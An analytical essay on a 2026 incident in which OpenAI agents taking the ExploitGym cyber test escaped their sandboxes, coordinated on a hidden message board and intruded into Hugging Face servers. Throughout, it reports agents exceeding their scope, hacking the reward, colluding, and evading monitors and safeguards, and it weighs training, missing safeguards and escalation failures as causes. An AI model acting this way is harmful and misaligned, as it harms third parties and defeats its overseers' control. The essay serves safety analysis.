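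The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must attack a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. They exploited flaws in the same service to reach the internet, where they found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

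*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

An investigator could ask why the agents attacked Hugging Face instead of giving up on their tasks, and examine the agents' training and the test itself. The investigator could also ask why nothing stopped them, and examine OpenAI's safeguards and staff.

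### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their own goals. Elsewhere in its report, it adds several more causes, and the type of evidence varies considerably from cause to cause.

| Contributing cause | Main evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Cheating became more common during training, and some of it earned reward | Correlational |
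| Persistence on seemingly impossible tasks | Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board | Correlational |
| Unauthorised communication | More than 70,000 messages and files | Direct record |
| Adopting other agents' goals | Agents' written reasoning, and the speed with which they joined in | Direct record, mostly read by AI |
| Missing safeguards | The production setup cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold | Experimental, but preliminary |
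| Unknown software flaws | Logs, and tests with the software's developer | Direct record, reproduced |
| Slow escalation | Staff had alerts in June and early July; newer monitors would have alerted them over a day before the breach | Direct record for the alerts, retrospective estimate for the monitors |

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits parts of the computing environment had both increased over the runs that produced the main model in the incident. But a model also becomes more capable during training, so it might probe more because it is better at it. OpenAI hasn't reported training a second copy with the loopholes closed, which would help to separate the effect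 of rewarded cheating from that of greater capability.

The figures on impossible tasks are striking. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Task for task, these came up on the message board about 47 times as often as the rest:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

This is still a correlation. Agents work longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to find the board. OpenAI did give agents different amounts of reasoning, and those with more were more likely to take part. That comes closer to an experiment because OpenAI set the amounts, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it spread them evenly across tasks and models.

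The messages clearly helped the agents carry out the attack. Agents pooled credentials and techniques, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. It is harder to tell how far the messages changed the agents' goals. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents on the board around the start of the attack, and over 90% of them soon joined in. But many agents had found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the group was probably more willing to join than agents picked at random would have been.

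Ambiguous instructions are a poor explanation for the intrusion, because the task limited agents to the specified flaw, and many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. A few hesitated and at least one refused, but none of them tried to alert a human.

### How much the missing safeguards would have done

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The agents also ran without the system prompt OpenAI uses to tell its commercial models to stay within bounds, and without the "auto-review" model that checks risky actions before they run.

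After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the production system prompt and harness (the software that runs a model as an agent), the rate could fall more than 100-fold. This is the only experiment OpenAI reports on the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. It credits the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another, and it doesn't give the starting rate or name the model it tested.

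Making each agent 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure does not necessarily make an incident 100 times less likely. Suppose 20,000 agents take the test and 5% of them, or 1,000, would compromise infrastructure. The production setup would reduce that number to 10. In the real incident, one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the other agents. Ten agents might have been enough to cause the incident, particularly if they could still talk to one another.

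OpenAI's other figures are retrospective estimates. It ran auto-review on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But the agents in those records had not been subject to auto-review. They looked for another route when something blocked them, so the records can't show how they would have responded to it.

The same applies to the monitors that read a model's reasoning. OpenAI says its current ones would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but somebody would still have had to stop the test. On June 27 responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. An earlier page would probably have helped only if staff had also had a firmer rule about what to do next. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish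 within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It doesn't report how many false alerts the monitors produce, which will affect how well staff follow that rule.

### What the agents were looking for

On motive, OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, meaning the program that marks the test. (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses the phrase "primarily driven" too, but there it means that the internal research model was the main one involved.)

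The agents became interested in the scorer because they mistakenly thought it would reject answers they already had. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. The instructions had warned that an agent would fail if it used any other approach, and the agents took a published paper on ExploitGym to mean that the scorer would read through their work to check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's version made no such check, and the answers would have passed. The agents went looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the marking worked, and they thought Hugging Face might have some.

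Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classify their motives. The analyst found interest in the scorer in 97 agents and interest in solutions or records of other attempts in 89, so it found both in at least 86. When it had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers say the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the classifications in detail.

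The busiest hour may also be unrepresentative, because most of the agents active then were joining something others had begun. The search for Hugging Face credentials seems to have started with an agent trying to open a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. Those records could have served either purpose.

The outside researchers' account is better supported, because they explain how they reached it and OpenAI gives no count of motives. The two accounts differ less than they first seem to, since in both the agents were trying to pass tasks they couldn't do as intended. The difference matters more for prevention. Hiding the solutions would do little to stop agents that are trying to learn how the scorer works. Telling the agents truthfully that nobody checked their method might have removed the reason for the attack, but they could then have submitted answers they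 got by cheating, and OpenAI might have taken the scores as real.

### The limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted computing credits, and used roughly $400,000 worth. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how effective the safeguards were, or how OpenAI handled the incident, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI for information about those subjects.

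The researchers had six days to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That was too much for people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These analyst agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The researchers didn't catch any of the analysts lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. Their findings about the number of messages and the order of events are therefore more reliable than their findings about motives.

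The obvious next step would be to replay some of the agents with the message board removed, or with a correct description of the scorer, but the outside team had no access to the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI stopped running that model on July 25 and told the team that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Someone could run the experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is still available, but the results might not carry over to the research model.

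### Was it proxy failure?

Training and the July test need separate answers.

The case for proxy failure during training is fairly good. OpenAI trained the model on a proxy, the reward for finishing a task. In the copied library and similar tasks, the reward went up while the agent did something its developers didn't want. A claim of proxy failure also needs evidence that the unwanted behaviour responds to optimisation, and probing of forbidden infrastructure did increase over one training run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication, however, stayed about level, although its more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. Without a comparison run, the link between the reward and the later behaviour is plausible but unproven.

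The intrusion itself fits the description of reward hacking less well, because breaking into Hugging Face could add nothing to the score the agents could already have had. The agents were attempting to hack the reward but misunderstood it, and tried to satisfy a check that, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, didn't exist.

Some agents put their own scores at risk by volunteering for experiments that were likely to wreck their runs, because the results might help the other agents. One still had a very large budget left when others persuaded it to give up its run. A model that had learned only to maximise its own score probably wouldn't do this, although some of the volunteers thought they were going to fail anyway. OpenAI believes the improvised messaging grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents is useful. If so, the agents' helpfulness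 towards each other spread to a setting where nobody wanted it, which looks more like goal misgeneralisation.

The test was also a poor proxy for what OpenAI wanted to measure. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Yet OpenAI's models had at some time produced correct answers to 78% of the tasks. If the lower estimate is right and applies to tasks as well as programs, the models answered at least about 70 tasks correctly that can't be solved in the intended way. Unless the estimate is too high, some of the successes were cheats, and the scores overstated the skill they were supposed to measure.

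So proxy failure probably helped produce the tendency to cheat. But calling the whole incident a Goodhart failure would leave out the mistaken belief about the scorer, the agents' willingness to work for one another, and the fact that they could get out.

### How the causes fit together

The incident was a chain, and most of its links needed several conditions at once.

| Stage | What it needed | What made it worse |
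|---|---|---|
| Agents look for ways around their tasks | Tasks they couldn't do as intended, and a tendency to try forbidden routes | Large reasoning budgets |
| Agents contact one another and reach the internet | A service that the sandboxes shared, with flaws that nobody knew about | Practice at improvised messaging during training |
| Hundreds of agents take up one project | The message board, willingness to help other agents, and the mistaken belief about the scorer | A few agents that handed out assignments |
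| Agents get into Hugging Face | Exposed credentials, and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems | Agents posting each discovery for the others |
| The intrusion continues for days | Missing safeguards, and earlier alerts that staff hadn't escalated | Tens of thousands of agents launched in the same tests |

Some of these conditions had backups. Wijk and colleagues identify the agent that started the main message board, and a tool for finding the decisive step might well flag its first message. But other agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier. Without the main board, agents might have gathered on the smaller one.

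The individual software flaws also had substitutes, and OpenAI's repair of the shared service came close to a natural experiment showing this. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. It took the service offline, rebuilt it, and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and over the next few days they found further flaws in the rebuilt service. Each flaw mattered to the route the agents actually took, but repairing a particular one only led them to look for another.

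The filters, the production prompt and the reviewer were all missing in July because the models were running in a research setting. Anyone who counted these safeguards as three independent defences would have overestimated the protection.

### The primary cause for repair

For deciding what to repair, the primary cause was the route from the sandbox to the internet through a shared service. Everything the agents did to Hugging Face went over the internet, so they could not have intruded without a way out of the sandbox. This attribution follows the rule of choosing the cause whose removal would have the largest effect, and it doesn't depend on settling the dispute about the agents' motive.

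I am highly confident in the claim about the past and much less confident in any particular repair. The July 5 repair failed within days. OpenAI has since removed the service from that research environment altogether, a much stronger measure than correcting its flaws. But in May, agents had also reached outside sites through a second service that OpenAI provided for controlled web access. Blocking outside access also does not change how the agents tend to behave. On July 19, agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which a better barrier around the whole company would not have prevented.

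Two easier repairs are possible, but both have drawbacks. OpenAI could add the production prompt to its tests. The 100-fold result suggests that this would help a lot, but it might also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI could also drop the 198 unsolved tasks, which would remove most of what the agents were discussing. But that would also remove any tasks that were very hard but solvable, which would show whether the next model is more dangerous.

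### The primary cause for prediction

The service is gone and the main model is locked away, but training that rewards agents for finishing tasks by forbidden routes could persist. That training is therefore the primary cause when the aim is to predict future failures.

The tendency had appeared before the July tests. On May 8, an agent completing a spreadsheet couldn't open the files it needed and tried to break into the shared service to get them. Four days later, an agent missing a protein database file left a note asking whether other agents had it. Neither task had anything to do with hacking. In both cases the task was broken and the model kept trying, a combination that could easily occur elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed their models hacking real systems during testing, so the problem may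 not be peculiar to OpenAI, although those incidents could have had other causes.

This is the least certain of the three attributions, because it rests on OpenAI's reviews of its own training records, and the outside researchers weren't allowed to examine the question. But someone could test it. If training is the main cause, new models trained in the same way should still try forbidden routes when given a broken task in a properly sealed sandbox, and models trained with the loopholes closed should do so much less. If both kinds do so equally often, the rewarded cheating probably mattered less than OpenAI's account suggests.

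### The primary cause for responsibility

For assigning responsibility, the primary cause was OpenAI's decision to resume the tests on July 7 before it understood what its agents had been doing. The company had chosen to run the tests with reduced safeguards, and it had been warned. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Responders saw the board again on June 27, and on July 5 they found a serious compromise. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. People in the company had the relevant information, but it hadn't reached those who needed it.

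These warnings may look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The staff who restarted the tests had repaired the flaws they knew about, and OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts had come to nothing. It acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response and says it is still reviewing how it handled them. Until someone outside the company also examines this, it will be hard to say whether the fault lay mostly with individuals, the escalation rules or pressure to get the tests running again.

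Hugging Face's systems also had flaws, and some of its users had left credentials exposed. For Hugging Face, these are the first things to fix. They are a weak reason to shift responsibility away from the company that launched the agents, though they could matter in a dispute over compensation.

In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins says that the law on AI-enabled hacking is unclear and that hacking a website is an offence only if someone does it knowingly. OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A negligence claim would instead depend on whether the company took reasonable care, and the July 7 decision would matter much more there. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

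Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, made requests of OpenAI without waiting for a legal resolution. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, and for the details of the hack so that others could study them. OpenAI could agree to both without first deciding whether the agents' target was the solutions or the scorer.
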